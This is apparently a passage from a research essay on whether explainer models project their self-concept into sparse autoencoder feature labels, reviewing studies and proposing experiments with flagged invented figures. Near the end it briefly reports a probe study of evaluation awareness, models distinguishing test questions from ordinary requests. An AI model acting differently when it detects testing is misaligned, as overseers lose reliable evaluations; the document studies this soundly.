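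Templeton and colleagues concluded that Claude's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is "heavily anthropomorphized". But some of the features they listed have a simpler explanation. One of their questions was "How are you doing?", which would suggest the reply "I'm fine" in any conversation.

Under this scheme, their caution about self-awareness, which they extend to malicious goals, warns against turning a label from another class, or from no class, into a class 3 claim. The entrapment feature is probably the most tempting one to misread this way. Its description concerns things confined in a bottle or a frame, and it was active when Claude answered questions about itself, but it does not follow that Claude feels trapped. A reader can make this error even when the label is accurate and the explainer has projected nothing.

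### How chat logs change the number of correct labels

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that contained no conversations in Claude's chat format. The features still applied to chats, but their activating examples came from other text. For the feature that seemed most tied to Claude's assistant persona, the examples include an interview, a video game character's lines and a secretary's report. An explainer that read only those passages would have little reason to write "AI assistant".

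The interpretability company Goodfire has trained SAEs on chats from the start. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE for Llama 3 8B trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. SAEs trained on web pages had interesting features but did not transfer as well to chat. The team suspected that many features that affect a chat model's behaviour occur on the special tokens of the chat format, which web pages lack. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes Goodfire's larger SAE, trained only on chat data, which has the features labeled "fictional AI assistant" and "will not lie". Many of its features relate to formatting tokens or to text that chats repeat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date.

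*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares SAEs trained on the two kinds of text, using a small Qwen chat model. An SAE trained on web text had no clean feature for refusing requests, while one trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M represented refusal much better. We should therefore expect a chat-trained SAE to have more features that are really about assistants, although neither team counted them.

The text used to train an SAE can differ from the text that explainers read. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on ordinary pre-training documents, then applied it to chats. The training text affects which features exist, and the labelling text affects which examples the explainer sees. Training on chats adds features that deserve class 2 labels, but using chats only for labelling can produce wrong class 2 labels, as with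 the apology feature.

A simple calculation shows how much the training text could matter. Let *b* be the share of features that deserve a class 2 label, *s* the share of those that get one, and *e* the share of all other features that get one by mistake. Then

share of labels in class 2 = *s*·*b* + *e*·(1 − *b*)

Suppose an explainer has *s* = 90% and *e* = 1% whichever SAE it works on. The values of *b* are also invented.

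| | SAE trained on documents | SAE trained on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Features that deserve a class 2 label (*b*) | 0.3% | 3% |
| Labels in class 2 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Class 2 labels that are unwarranted | 79% | 26% |

The explainer is equally prone to error in both columns. Its class 2 labels are much more likely to be right for the chat-trained SAE, even though writing almost three times as many of them might look like projection.

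In practice, *s* and *e* would probably change too. Goodfire found that when a feature responded on special tokens, its explainer, Claude, typically described the tokens and missed what the feature stored about the conversation. Chat-trained SAEs have many such features, so some that concern the assistant may get labels about punctuation or formatting.

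## Comparing explainer models on the same features

That calculation used fixed error rates for the explainer. Real explainers' error rates presumably differ from one another, which researchers can check by giving several explainers the same features and comparing their labels. They have done this a few times, but mostly to see which explainer's labels score best. Nobody appears to have published a count of self-referential labels by explainer, which would be the most basic direct evidence about projection.

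The closest existing analysis is in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which compares the wording of labels across groups of features, such as those with high and low scores on the paper's measure of interpretability. Labels averaged about 22 to 24 words in each group, but their content differed. The same kind of analysis could count self-reference in labels from different explainers. Until someone does that, the evidence is indirect. We know roughly how much labels change with the explainer, but not whether words like "awareness" become more or less common.

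### Gemini Flash against GPT-4o-mini

Van der Ben and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of two explainers, using about 250 features each from Pythia-160M, a small research model with no assistant training, and Apertus-8B Instruct, a larger multilingual assistant. The explainers were Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which are similar in general ability. For each feature, both received the same ten passages, with the responding tokens highlighted, and the same prompt, which described the task as interpreting features of a language model and called for one or two sentences. Gemini Flash then scored all the labels.

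Gemini Flash graded its own labels, but it doesn't seem to have favoured them. On Apertus, GPT-4o-mini's labels averaged slightly higher on all four scores. On Pythia, they averaged slightly higher on simulation and slightly lower on the other three. No gap was larger than 0.04.

Averages can match even if the explainers disagree about individual features. To measure this, the team used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

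ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is how much scores vary from one feature to another, and σ²_within is how much a single feature's score varies when the explainer changes. If these were 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC would be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, so three quarters of the variation would come from differences between features. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one under 0.5 is poor.

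The last two columns below can serve as a control. They come from a separate experiment in which Gemini Flash reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.

| Score | Different explainer, Pythia | Different explainer, Apertus | Same label reworded, Pythia | Same label reworded, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Simulation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
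| Purity | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Simulation scores barely changed when labels were reworded but changed a lot when the explainer changed, which suggests that the two explainers' labels often differed in content as well as style. Purity shows the same pattern, most clearly on Apertus. Fuzzing is unstable even when a label's meaning stays the same, so its low figures are weak evidence about explainers. However, Gemini Flash did both the rewording and the scoring, which may make the effect of rewording look smaller than it is.

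Even on detection, the most stable score, the explainers disagreed about which features were the most interpretable. On Pythia, their top-ten lists shared one feature, which is 2.56 times the overlap expected by chance. Detection scores were close together, so a small change could easily reorder the features.

The explainer still accounted for only 5% to 11% of the variance in scores, depending on the score and the target model, while the random choice of passages accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores. If two explainers had read different passages, a difference between their labels could easily have come from the passages.

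Coding the existing labels for projection would probably tell us little. The team chose features at random from SAEs trained on a general text collection, where few features are likely to concern assistants. At the invented rate of 0.3% used earlier for such SAEs, we would expect fewer than one of 250 features to deserve a label about AI text.

### Similar labels can hide a change of vocabulary

The team also compared the wording of the labels. They turned each label into a vector with a small language model and took the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The two explainers' labels for the same feature had an average similarity of 0.85 on Pythia and 0.84 on Apertus. Reworded labels scored about 0.95, and labels that one explainer wrote from different text collections scored 0.84 and 0.82. By this measure, changing the explainer altered the labels about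 as much as changing the text collection did.

Labels can be very different even at a similarity of 0.85. For one Apertus feature, Gemini Flash wrote "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" after reading passages from one collection and a label about assembly language after reading computer code. That feature's four labels had an average similarity of 0.836.

Highly similar labels don't guarantee stable scores either. Five samples of passages for a Pythia feature produced almost identical labels about algebraic equations, with an average similarity of 0.964, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues concluded that researchers can't use similarity as an easy check on whether scores are reliable.

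Average similarity would be an even worse check for projection, because a small shift in vocabulary would barely change it. Suppose that for 3% of features, one explainer writes "self-aware statements" where the other writes "first-person statements", and that each of these differences lowers the feature's similarity by 0.15. The average would fall by only 0.0045, which would go unnoticed because similarities in the real data varied between features with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

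Two labels can also share hardly any words and still belong in the same class. On Neuronpedia, the Gemma 3 feature labelled "language model identity" has a second label that opens with "self-referential AI meta-discussion". Both belong in class 2, so someone has to code the labels by meaning.

### Do stronger explainers write better labels?

Usually they do, according to Puri and colleagues, who compared six explainers ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Besides purity, their clarity and faithfulness measures matter here. Clarity is high if a model that knows only the label can write text that activates the feature. Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's strength makes the target model write more about the labelled concept.

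Clarity rose from 0.39 with the smallest explainer, a 1B model, to 0.61 with GPT-4o, and purity rose from 0.35 to 0.73. Much of that gain came from replacing the 1B model, which often failed to follow the required answer format, with a 3B model. Faithfulness hardly differed among the better explainers, at 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

An experiment on projection therefore also has to hold the explainers' ability roughly constant. A weak explainer might label a pronoun feature "self-awareness" because it missed the grammatical pattern, which would have nothing to do with its self-concept. Comparing Llama 3.2 1B with GPT-4o would mix the effects of ability and self-concept.

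Puri and colleagues also mention a possible limitation that they did not measure. A language model might label a feature for a concept in English text with just the concept, but add the name of the language if the text is in any other language. This bias would resemble projection in that what the model treats as normal would determine what the label includes. An explainer that treated assistant text as normal might similarly leave "AI" out of labels that should contain it.

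*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes more recent explainers. It compares labels by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, taken from Neuronpedia, with labels by an explainer trained for the paper. Its main measure, generative accuracy, is similar to clarity. Another model writes passages to fit the label, and the label scores well if those passages activate the feature. The table gives the results as percentages, for two layers of each target model.

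| Target model and layer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

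GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from different companies, which trained them to describe themselves differently. Their labels scored within three percentage points of each other in five of the six rows. This is not evidence against projection, because if 1% of features were about selves or AI, an explainer that got every one of them wrong would lose at most one point.

The SAEExplainer column needs more care because that explainer receives the feature's direction instead of passages, so any difference between it and the others could come from the input. It was also first trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's labels from Neuronpedia, so it could have picked up any habits of wording in them. A second stage of training rewarded labels that led to passages that activated the feature. This would discourage wrong labels, but not odd wording that still led to the right passages.

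The paper gives a good example of settling a disagreement between explainers by testing both labels against the feature. GPT-5 labelled one Llama feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", while SAEExplainer labelled it as film titles containing the word "Hates". A passage written to fit GPT-5's label, full of verbs like "checks" and "signs", did not activate the feature at all. A passage listing invented films with "Hates" in their titles activated it strongly, which showed that SAEExplainer's label was better.

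### One label, many features

Explainers can also differ in how often they reuse a description. He, Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often features with very different directions received very similar labels. The rate was 15.92% for GPT-4o-mini's labels, 6.66% for Claude's and 3.74% for SAEExplainer's. For example, GPT-4o-mini began its labels for a web page styling feature and a database code feature with the same phrase, "Technical terms related to". These rates are better evidence of a difference in vocabulary than the scores are, but they concern how general the words are, not what they refer to.

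People reuse labels as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features from two small models and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared their label with at least one other. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, and McCann calculated that the label supplies about 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

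McCann expects machine labels to collide at least as often, but did not measure this. The 82.1% may also be unusually high. Many of the hand-labelled features concern singular and plural grammar, so they have a lot in common, and most of their labels are three words or shorter.

Ordinary scores don't penalize this. McCann shows that two features with the same label must get the same detection score if they respond to the same test passages. McCann's alternative is to pick pairs of similar features and find passages that activate one but not the other. A scorer given only the label then has to pick the passage that activates the labeled feature. If the label is equally true of both features, the scorer would be right about half the time.

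This matters for self-referential labels because "AI assistant" could fairly describe features for apologies, refusals and greetings. An explainer that uses that label whenever a chatbot is speaking would produce a high count of class 2 labels. Most of them might be true, but they would be useless for telling the features apart, and it would be hard to tell whether the explainer was projecting or defaulting to a generic label.

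### A direct test

The missing experiment would not cost much. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is about $1 to $6 per 1,000 features, so the main expense would be people's time.

1. Choose the features before reading any labels. Take one random sample, and a separate sample of features that respond when chatbots talk about themselves.
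2. Give every explainer the same passages, the same prompt and the same word limit.
3. Ask each explainer to label every feature twice, in separate conversations.
4. Remove the explainers' names, shuffle the labels and have two people sort them into the three classes.
5. For each pair of explainers, count the features to which only one of them gave a self-referential label.

The random sample shows how common self-referential labels are, and the other sample provides enough ambiguous cases to study. The two need separate analysis because pooling them would inflate the overall rate. Labelling each feature twice shows how often the same explainer's labels differ.

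The labels need a word limit because longer ones are more likely to include a stray term like "self-awareness". Van der Ben and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer labels, and repeated their comparison with a limit of ten words. On Apertus, this lowered the simulation scores of both explainers, so a somewhat looser limit might be better. A limit would also help keep the coders blind to which explainer wrote each label, because they could otherwise learn to recognise the wordier one.

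A Qwen 3.5 model and a Llama model of similar ability would be a promising pair of explainers to compare. In DeTure's survey, Qwen 3.5 models usually denied having preferences or experience, while Llama models almost never did. If denial affects labels, the two explainers should label the same features differently.

In an invented example with 1,000 features, explainer A gives 60 of them a self-referential label, explainer B gives 35, and 20 features get one from both.

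| | B: self-referential | B: other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: self-referential | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A: other label | 15 | 925 | 940 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test is designed for paired data like this. It ignores the 945 features on which A and B agree, and asks whether the other 55 are split more unevenly than chance would explain. If *b* is the number that only A labelled as self-referential and *c* the number that only B did, the statistic is

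(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

If the two explainers were equally likely to write such labels, a value this large would come up about once in a thousand experiments. The usual cutoff of one in twenty corresponds to a value of 3.84. A's rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than B's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9 points. Treating the results as two separate samples would ignore the fact that both explainers labelled the same features, and would give a statistic of only 6.9.

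Raw agreement would be misleading here too. A and B agree on 94.5% of features, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.39.

This test assumes that the features are independent, but collisions suggest that they may not be. If 30 of A's 40 extra labels went to near-copies of one feature for chatbot greetings, the test would count what is effectively one labeling decision 30 times. Grouping similar features and counting each group once would avoid this.

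The combined count can also hide opposite errors in different classes. Testing each class separately solves this but leaves fewer disagreements per test. If class 3 had only five, even a 5 to 0 split would happen by chance one time in sixteen. Five explainers also make ten pairs to compare, so the cutoff must be stricter. Dividing the usual one in twenty by ten gives one in 200, which the invented result would still pass.

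### Which explainer is right?

The invented result shows that A and B differ, but several different situations could produce it. If all 60 of A's self-referential labels are right, B missed 40 features and mislabelled 15. If only the 20 shared labels are right, A made 40 mistakes and B made 15. If all 35 of B's self-referential labels are right, A is projecting onto the 40 features that only it labelled this way.

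Choosing between these requires testing the features. At least one explainer gave a self-referential label to 75 of them (20 + 40 + 15), few enough to examine individually. Features that deserve such a label but got one from neither explainer are harder to find, because they are among the other 925. If a researcher checks 100 of those at random and none deserves a self-referential label, the true rate among the 925 could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 28 missed features. Checking 300 and finding none would lower that to about nine.

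Even if the tests show that A is wrong about most of its extra labels, the errors may not come from its self-concept, because A and B also differ in many other ways, including the text they learned from and the words they generally tend to use. A stronger experiment would use one model in both roles and change only its self-concept, for example with the fine-tuning that Hao and Ho used, while keeping the counting and the statistic the same. If the model wrote more unwarranted self-referential labels under one self-concept than under another, that would be direct evidence of projection.

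The 20 shared labels need as much scrutiny as the labels on which the explainers disagree. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use agreement among explainers as a sign of reliability, but warn that it may reflect shared biases. A shared bias is quite likely for self-referential labels, since many explainers have learned similar things to say about themselves. If that leads all of them to call a pronoun feature "self-awareness", adding more explainers would only make the wrong label look more reliable.

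## Comparing explainers with human labellers

Human labellers can help test for a bias that explainer models share, because people don't learn to describe themselves as AIs. If explainers wrote more self-referential labels than people did after reading the same passages, the explainers' self-concepts would be one plausible reason. Researchers have compared explainers with people since 2023, but only on scores, ratings and predictions. None of them seems to have counted which group writes "awareness" more often, so the evidence from people is also indirect.

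### People's labels, machines' scores

In 2023, OpenAI had contractors write and evaluate explanations of neurons, and concluded that even GPT-4 did worse than people. A year later, EleutherAI listed as a key finding that explanations by language models "are similar to explanations found by humans". One member of the team wrote the human explanations, labelling 35 GPT-2 features, while the models labelled 350. EleutherAI judged similarity by detection and fuzzing scores rather than by wording. It also cautioned that people don't always write labels with those scores in mind, and that labels people find good might need different measures.

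Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, reporting that their labels for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had "similar quality to a human expert on automated metrics". Similar quality on these metrics does not rule out projection, because if a person writes "first-person statements" and an explainer writes "self-awareness", a scorer may find the right passages with either label.

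The scores might also have a ceiling. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that runs experiments on a feature before labelling it. It scored no better than EleutherAI's standard pipeline, whose labels they say fail 38% of the time. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels, to find out whether the agent was too weak or the scores couldn't register an improvement. If there is a ceiling, people and machines could get equal scores even when their labels really differ.

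*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a fair test of wording. For 30 features of Gemma 2 2B, three annotators received the same activating examples as the explainer and nearly the same instructions. They described each feature in one sentence of at most 30 words, then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. On average, 97.3% of each annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. The scores based on these predictions agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the annotator.

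This procedure produces human and machine labels from the same evidence, which is what a study of projection needs, but the paper compares only the predictions. The annotators had high-school-level English, which may have limited their vocabulary and would complicate a comparison of wording. The instructions also gave both sides the same sample labels, including one about "verbs related to decision-making and preferences", which would tend to make their wording more alike.

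### People as judges of machine labels

People can rate labels more quickly than they can write them. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had six graduate students rate labels for 100 randomly chosen features of Gemma 2 2B. The students judged how well each label described what activates the feature, and how well it described the feature's effect on the model's output. GPT-4o mini had written all the labels, some from activating examples, some from the tokens each feature promotes, and some from a combination of evidence.

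The students preferred the labels from activating examples on the first question and those from promoted tokens on the second. The combined labels did best on both. The team warns that the first result may be biased, because the students checked those labels against the same data the explainer had used.

GPT-4o mini gave one of the paper's example features a label about "self-reflection" and "the exploration of identity" when it worked from promoted tokens. When it worked from the tokens whose scores rose most after the team amplified the feature, it wrote a label about the term "general". The same explainer wrote both labels, presumably with the same self-concept, so the difference must come from the evidence or the prompt that went with it.

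A student who rates the label "the exploration of identity" starts with the machine's phrase and judges whether it fits. Read loosely, it often will, so raters probably accept some projected labels. Agreement between raters doesn't solve this. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of machine interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the system's scores. They agreed on whether the interpretation was good enough for 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of 0.83. But both had read the same machine wording, so they could have accepted it for the same bad reason.

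### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used no labels. Their judges read five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activated a feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not that one. Highlighting marked the tokens that activated the feature in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The judge had to identify the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The features came from SmolLM2 135M, a very small model, and Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges.

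Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. The researchers then checked whether the features that were easy for one judge were easy for another:

| Judges compared | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 40 | 0.87 |
| People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ 32B, the closest pair of models | 56 | 0.91 |

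These correlations don't establish that models think more like each other than like people. With 56 features, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.74 to 0.90 around 0.84 and from 0.85 to 0.95 around 0.91. The models also answered 100 questions per feature and the human judges only 10 to 20, so the models' accuracies contain less noise, which raises the correlation between models. The correlation between two people is based on only three to five questions per feature. On those same 40 features, Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other.

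More importantly, these correlations measure whether judges agree about which features are coherent, not whether they would label them the same way. Suppose four passages contain first-person statements and the intruder is a football report. A judge who thinks the common theme is "first person" and a judge who thinks it is "self-awareness" will both pick the football report. They could agree on every question and still write labels in different classes. Only an intruder that fits one theme but not the other would separate them, such as a recipe written in the first person, which fits "first person" but not "self-awareness".

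The task is still a good way to choose features for a labelling study, because there is little point in arguing over a feature's label if its passages have nothing visible in common.

### Three explainers, three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues built an interface for checking the labels of an entire SAE and tried it on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 activating examples and three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Nobody knows the true label of any feature, so they use consensus among the explainers as a stand-in for truth, much as social scientists check whether independent coders agree.

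The software splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. The weights of each explainer's phrases add up to 1. A group's weight counts fully if all three explainers contributed to it, counts half if two did, and doesn't count if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of the counted weights divided by three.

In a hypothetical example, three explainers each write two phrases about a pronoun feature, so each phrase weighs ½. All three write "first-person statements", two add "self-awareness", and the third adds "informal tone". "First-person statements" has a total weight of 1.5 and counts in full, "self-awareness" has a total weight of 1 and counts by half, and "informal tone" adds nothing, so the consensus is (1.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67. If the third explainer had also written "self-awareness", the consensus would have risen to 1 even though the labels would have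 been worse.

Kim and colleagues know that explainers may share biases, so they also score every label automatically by fuzzing, detection, and similarity to the passages. These scores are a weak safeguard against projection because unwarranted labels can score well too.

Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability did the human check. Each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. The researchers placed only 88, 85 and 106 of the 16,384 features in a final category by hand. The totals in the table include the classifier's decisions.

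| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy: the examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Label misses a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Label misses the context, such as topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

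The three experts' totals are close for the two large categories, and all three blamed most failures on the SAE, not the explainers. Their totals differ most for missed surface patterns. A pronoun feature labelled "self-awareness" would probably be counted in that category, because the scheme has categories only for what labels leave out, not for what they wrongly add. One expert said surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings, so people may make the same mistake.

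To check the results, one author relabelled the 233 features that at least one expert had judged, after consulting Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones. Each expert's full results scored between 0.37 and 0.41, slightly better than the 0.36 from automatic scores alone. But the decisions the experts made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling all three experts gave 0.62, mainly because between them they had looked at every feature in the test.

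Human judgment evidently helped where people read the passages but didn't extend well to features they never saw. The reference is only one author's view, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and a language model's reasoning helped form it.

### How a machine's wording influences people

The second expert usually read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as needing revision. Later, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and decided the labels were fine. The expert reversed two other decisions in the same way. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person sees. They did not observe it in the other two experts, who read the passages first.

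It's unclear which of the second expert's decisions about "missing" was the mistake. Either way, the expert was checking whether the machine's word fit the passages instead of looking for what they had in common.

Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but larger experiments on other kinds of text had similar results. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations with themes from a fixed list. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. People working without help chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested, while those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them. Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

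One rare theme, about basing decisions on data, went from 4 uses to 19. Self-referential labels are also rare, so if human labellers saw an explainer's occasional "self-awareness" label first, it could become fairly common among their own labels.

The experiment also shows how anchoring can hide differences between a model's labels and people's. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unaided people. That could reflect tendencies the two models share, though people also tend to be less consistent on subjective tasks.

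Even experts seem to be influenced by a model's labels. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts. The experts agreed with 44% of GPT-4's topic labels when they worked alone and 71% when they could see its labels. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, so a team with thousands of features to check would understandably want to show people the machine's labels.

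### People see minds in things too

Hiding the machine labels from human labellers prevents anchoring, but people also tend to see minds in things that have none. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. The task was similar to labelling a feature, since the students had to put a pattern into words and nobody had suggested that it involved minds.

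Human-written feature labels may show the same habit, such as the "authenticity" and "identity" that Neuronpedia users wrote for the "who they are" neuron. No published study appears to measure how often human labellers do this. When asked directly, in the survey by Kim, Street and colleagues, people rated chatbots' minds about as low as unmodified chat models did, but rated animals' minds higher than the models did. People and explainers might therefore label features about animals differently even if neither is projecting.

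*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which used crowd workers to judge descriptions of units in vision models, warns that these workers often make errors and may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise. A crowd worker might therefore choose "identity" over "clauses beginning with *who* or *what*" only because it is simpler.

A human baseline is therefore more informative for some classes of label than for others. Suppose tests have shown that none of 200 features should have a self-referential label, and that people and an explainer label them as follows. The numbers are invented.

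| Unwarranted labels | People | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, human selfhood | 24 | 26 |
| Class 2, AI text | 3 | 15 |

The near tie in class 1 would not rule out projection by the explainer, because people might reach similar results through anthropomorphism. The gap in class 2 would be stronger evidence of projection, since people have little reason to bring AI into a passage that doesn't mention it. But it wouldn't be proof, because an explainer trained on many chat logs might predict AI text everywhere, whatever its self-concept.

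### A fairer comparison

*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of automated scoring in schools, is a useful example to follow. Seven people labelled 150 items without seeing the language model's answers. The researchers measured how well the people agreed with one another and with the models, and calculated the models' accuracy separately for each class.

A study of feature labels could work the same way. Human labellers would read the same passages as the explainers, under the same word limit, and write their labels before seeing any from a machine. They would also have to work without a chatbot, so that none of their labels were machine-written. Half of them could receive instructions that never mention AI. The instructions in Jin and colleagues' study began by telling people that they were studying neurons in a neural network, which might be enough to make someone write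 "AI" in a label.

Several people should label each feature, but taking a majority vote could make common errors more frequent, even though it filters out rare ones. If each of five people independently has a 20% chance of writing an unwarranted "identity" label, a majority will do so for only 6% of features. If the passages are so suggestive that each person has a 60% chance, a majority will do so for 68%. The researchers should therefore keep all five labels and report how many fall into each class.

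Two coders who don't know which labels came from people would then sort all the labels into classes. The study would need to report agreement among the labellers separately for each class, because a single figure could hide poor agreement on the rare classes. Krippendorff's alpha is suitable because it corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but works with any number of labellers.

None of this would be very expensive. The experts using *DECODE* averaged 45 to 56 seconds to judge a feature's labels. If writing a label takes two minutes, five labels for each of 200 features would take about 33 hours and cost around $2,300 at the $70 an hour Kim and colleagues paid.

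Behavioural tests would cover the features that people and explainers classify differently, and those that people disagree about among themselves. They would also cover a random sample of the features everyone agrees on, because people and explainers can both mistake a feature that responds to a pronoun for one that represents a self.

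## Testing a suspect label against its feature

Suppose an explainer labels a feature "the model's awareness of itself". In every activating example, a chatbot describes its own limits, with lines like "I'm a language model, and I know my answers can be wrong". The label belongs in class 3 because it describes the target model's own state. Researchers have run most of the tests this hypothetical feature would need, but on real features with other labels.

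### Changing one thing at a time

A good way to start is to write versions of an activating example, each with one change, and see which ones activate the feature. The columns below give the predictions of four labels that are more modest than the suspect one.

| Text | First-person statements | Text about machines | Chatbots describing themselves | Knowing one's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot: "I'm a language model, and I know my answers can be wrong" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
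| A person: "I'm a nurse, and I know my answers can be wrong" | yes | no | no | yes |
| A robot in a novel: "I'm a robot, and I know my answers can be wrong" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Third person: "It's a language model, and it knows its answers can be wrong" | no | yes | no | yes |

If the nurse's sentence activates the feature about as strongly as the chatbot's, the feature is not specific to the model and the label is wrong. If only the chatbot's sentence activates it, the label may be right, but the feature may instead represent "chatbots describing themselves", which implies nothing about the target's state. A researcher would need to compare average activations across dozens of these sets, because one sentence can activate a feature for an unrelated reason.

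The robot is worth including because a model may associate an AI saying "I" mainly with fiction. Šekrst found 765 passages of an AI saying "I" in the output of Pythia models, which have no assistant training. Of these, 74% came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot.

A matched design can greatly change a conclusion, as Devbunova (2026) shows in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. Devbunova trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on Llama 3.1 8B to tell test questions from ordinary requests. The probe flagged 98.8% of the test questions and none of the ordinary requests. But the test questions came from benchmarks, which have a recognisable layout, such as four lettered answers. When Devbunova had ordinary requests rewritten in that layout, the probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect.

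A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and layout, wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. It also caught every conversational test question, while the first probe had caught none. But those questions all came from one dataset, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

To test whether our feature concerns the target itself, the same words have to appear in different parts of a conversation; changing the wording can't show this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They put identical texts in the assistant's message, the user's message or the system message, which normally holds the developer's instructions. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. In seven of the 13, the model's answers also correctly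 identified which messages were its own. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 if the message was its own, and no more than 0.07 otherwise.

Some models therefore internally mark text as their own, and a label that referred to this marking could be correct. Our feature should go through the same test. If the feature responds to the chatbot's sentence wherever that sentence appears, it tracks a kind of text. If it responds to everything in the assistant's message, including recipes, "the assistant's turn" would be a better label. A label like "awareness of itself" could fit only if the feature responds to self-description in the assistant's message and much less to the same words from a user. Even then, Li and colleagues' idea of a self is purely functional and leaves subjective experience aside.

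### Is it only a phrase?

The feature might respond to a few stock phrases, such as "language model", regardless of context. Inserting those phrases into a cake recipe would test this.

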